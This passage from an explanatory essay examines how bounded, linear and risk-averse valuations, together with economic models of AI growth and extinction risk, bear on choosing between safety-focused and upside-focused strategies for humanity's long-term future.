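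A bounded view also has to combine good and bad. It can put a ceiling on the value of all good things and a separate floor under all bad things, then add the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a view gives great weight to tiny amounts of suffering. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and puts one star's worth of resources to bad use. If one star's worth of good is more than halfway to the ceiling, then one star's worth of bad is more than halfway to the floor, so the whole future achieves less than half of what it could. Someone with this view would have to lower P a lot, because almost no cosmic civilisation would be free enough of bad things to count as a success.

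### Being unsure which view is right

Many people are unsure how value grows with resources and want to give some weight to each plausible view. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who gives equal credence to three views. Two are the linear and bounded valuations of the running example. The third is the same as the bounded one for good futures but has no floor, and the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. On this third view, the upside-focused strategy is worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000, or about −999, because of its 10% chance of dystopia.

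Averaging the three views requires a common unit, and there are several ways to choose one:

- Extinction-to-best assumes that the step from extinction to the best feasible future is equally large on every view.
- Variance normalisation rescales each view so that its values have the same spread over some fixed set of possible outcomes.
- Pairwise comparison looks for things that two views seem to agree about, and uses those to line up their scales.

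The pairwise method puts the views on a shared scale in two steps. First, the linear view and the view without a floor both count each further unit of suffering in full, so both should value the worst feasible future at −10,000. On the linear view, the best feasible future is as good as the worst is bad, so it must be worth +10,000. Second, the two bounded views value good futures identically, so both value the best feasible future at 1. On the shared scale, a common-sense utopia is worth 1 to the linear valuer and 0.8 on the bounded views. These values are close, but the linear valuer thinks a future 10,000 times better than that utopia is possible.

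The following averages use the original probabilities, with q at zero. In the variance row, spread is calculated as if the four outcomes were equally likely. Each row has its own unit, so values can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-to-best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Variance normalisation | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

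Extinction-to-best makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction, while pairwise comparison makes it ten times as good as safety. Variance normalisation gives a close result that depends on the assumed set of outcomes. Under the different assumptions in MacAskill and Moorhouse's own calculation, variance normalisation puts safety narrowly ahead.

They reject extinction-to-best because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the cosmos. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned of the discovery should have cut the linear view's influence on ordinary decisions by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is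 worse than the opposite choices according to every view under consideration.

If the pairwise method is right, someone who is unsure about linear value will act much like someone who is convinced of it. If they split their remaining credence evenly between the other two views, they will prefer the bet to safety until their credence in the linear view falls below about 8%. If they give all three views equal credence, q has to reach about 0.50 before they prefer safety, compared with 0.61 on the linear view alone. To favor safety, they therefore need the arguments about q and P almost as much as a committed linear valuer does.

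One could reply that the linear view should have less influence in our world. If people had to divide influence between the views before knowing what kind of world they lived in, linear valuers would want most of theirs in worlds where they could create even more value than in this one, perhaps an infinite amount, and might accept very little here. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this idea but draw no firm conclusion about which method is right. Someone unsure between the views can therefore defend either strategy.

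### What economic models find

Economists have calculated how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits of AI, and how the answer changes with the curvature of utility. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. A parameter γ sets the curvature of utility, which is linear in consumption if γ is 0 and logarithmic if γ is 1. If γ is above 1, utility approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

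In this model, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption in the United States today. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before society should stop, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in either case.

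A planner with linear utility never chooses to stop the AI, because expected consumption after T years is proportional to e^((0.10 − 0.01)T), which keeps rising. This is a slower version of Tyler Cowen's double-or-nothing game. After 500 years the chance of having survived is below 1%, and the planner still wants to continue.

A second model treats the danger as a single risk at the moment of adoption. These are the largest risks of extinction worth accepting:

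| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The last column shows that curvature is a limited source of caution. In this model, people don't tire of extra years of life the way they tire of extra consumption. Jones notes that a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan, because that doubles the number of people alive at any time. By the same reasoning, they would accept a risk of up to 99.9% to multiply the number of good lives by a thousand.

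A linear valuer can therefore accept what economists believe about diminishing returns to consumption and still favour the drastic bet. γ describes how one person's wellbeing depends on their own consumption, so the fact that a person would gain little from a thousandth television doesn't show that each additional happy world is worth less than the last.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find an even sharper contrast. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with much faster AI-driven growth that carries a one-off risk of immediate extinction. If AI raises growth to 30% a year and people discount the future at 1%, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 69% risk of extinction. If the paper's curvature parameter is set to 2 instead, the planner would accept a risk of only about seven in a million.

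That last figure is thousands of times smaller than the few per cent in Jones's model, even though utility has the same curvature in both. Much of the difference comes from how close people already are to the maximum utility. In Jones's model with γ at 2, present consumption provides six-sevenths of it. The figures in Growiec and Prettner imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value and already provides 99.998% of the maximum. People that close to the maximum have little to gain, so they should refuse almost any gamble. As with the common-sense utopia, the general shape of the curve matters less than where the modest outcome lies on it.

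Even the bold planner, with logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, would give up about 98% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The same planner can therefore accept a 69% risk when there is no alternative and still spend nearly everything to remove a much smaller one. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety under either assumption about curvature.

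A concave valuation doesn't always favour delay, because the status quo may be dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that successful superintelligence would extend their average remaining life from about 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If the value of a life instead rises with the square root of its remaining years, the maximum acceptable risk is still about 83%. If that value is bounded and reaches half its upper limit at 40 years, the maximum acceptable risk is about 49%.

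When Bostrom allows for progress in safety research, the best delay in most of his cases is no more than a few years. A concave valuer who cares only about people alive today would therefore delay less than a linear valuer who gives future generations full weight.

### Low variance and safety

A bounded valuer and someone who follows a risk-averse decision rule may both reject the drastic bet, but for reasons that can lead to very different policies. If only a narrow spread of outcomes mattered, certain extinction would be ideal because it has no spread, yet in the running example it is worth 0 on both valuations, less than either strategy.

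Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, develops this problem with a donor who can fund one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance that humanity will soon go extinct by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The donor can also do nothing. The model measures value in years of extremely happy human life, so it is linear:

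| Future | Value | Chance if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Since a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation. An expected-value maximiser therefore prefers the Fund to doing nothing, and prefers doing nothing to the Quiet End Foundation.

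The order can reverse under a rule that starts from the worst outcome and transforms the probability of doing better. With an exponent of 1.5, the weight on the long happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the long miserable future rises from one in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The weight on the miserable future is then nearly five times the weight on the happy one, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

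The rule is not extreme by everyday standards. A birdwatcher who followed it and enjoyed every new species equally would choose a guaranteed 36 new species over an even chance of 100 or none. Many people would find that choice reasonable but still be appalled by the advice about extinction.

In the running example, the fourth-power rule, a harsher version, also ranks the safety-focused option above the bet, but it scores that option less than 0.0001 above certain extinction. If the safety-focused option had a 1% chance of dystopia and a 4% chance of extinction, the rule would rank certain extinction above it, even though the option's expected linear value would still be positive, at about 0.04.

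Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should sometimes act on the attitudes of those who do. He imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight towards a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five of them would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree on the probabilities and how good or bad each result would be. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone making a decision that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. If he is right, even a linear valuer might have to apply a risk-averse rule when the future of humanity is at stake.

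This extension is hard to apply to future people. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the decision affects which people will exist. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our choices may also change what attitudes future people have. A total utilitarian can reject the extension more directly, because if only the sum of wellbeing matters, other people's dislike of risk counts only insofar as it affects their wellbeing.

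Pettigrew doesn't say whether people should accept his conclusion or take it as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. The same problem can arise without a special decision rule. On the view that values dystopia at −10,000, adding a 0.01% chance of dystopia to the safety-focused option lowers its value from 0.77 to −0.23, which is worse than extinction. A valuation with an upper bound but no lower bound seems to offer the strongest case for caution, yet it can imply that ending humanity is better than accepting a very small risk of something worse.

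*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* points out that someone who dreads a long miserable future can also try to make it less likely without ending humanity, for instance by working to prevent a permanent dictatorship. In the running example, shifting the bet's 10% chance of dystopia to the best feasible future would add 0.2 to the bet's value on both the linear and the bounded view. Extinction would prevent dystopia just as surely, but it would also prevent every good future that either person hopes for.
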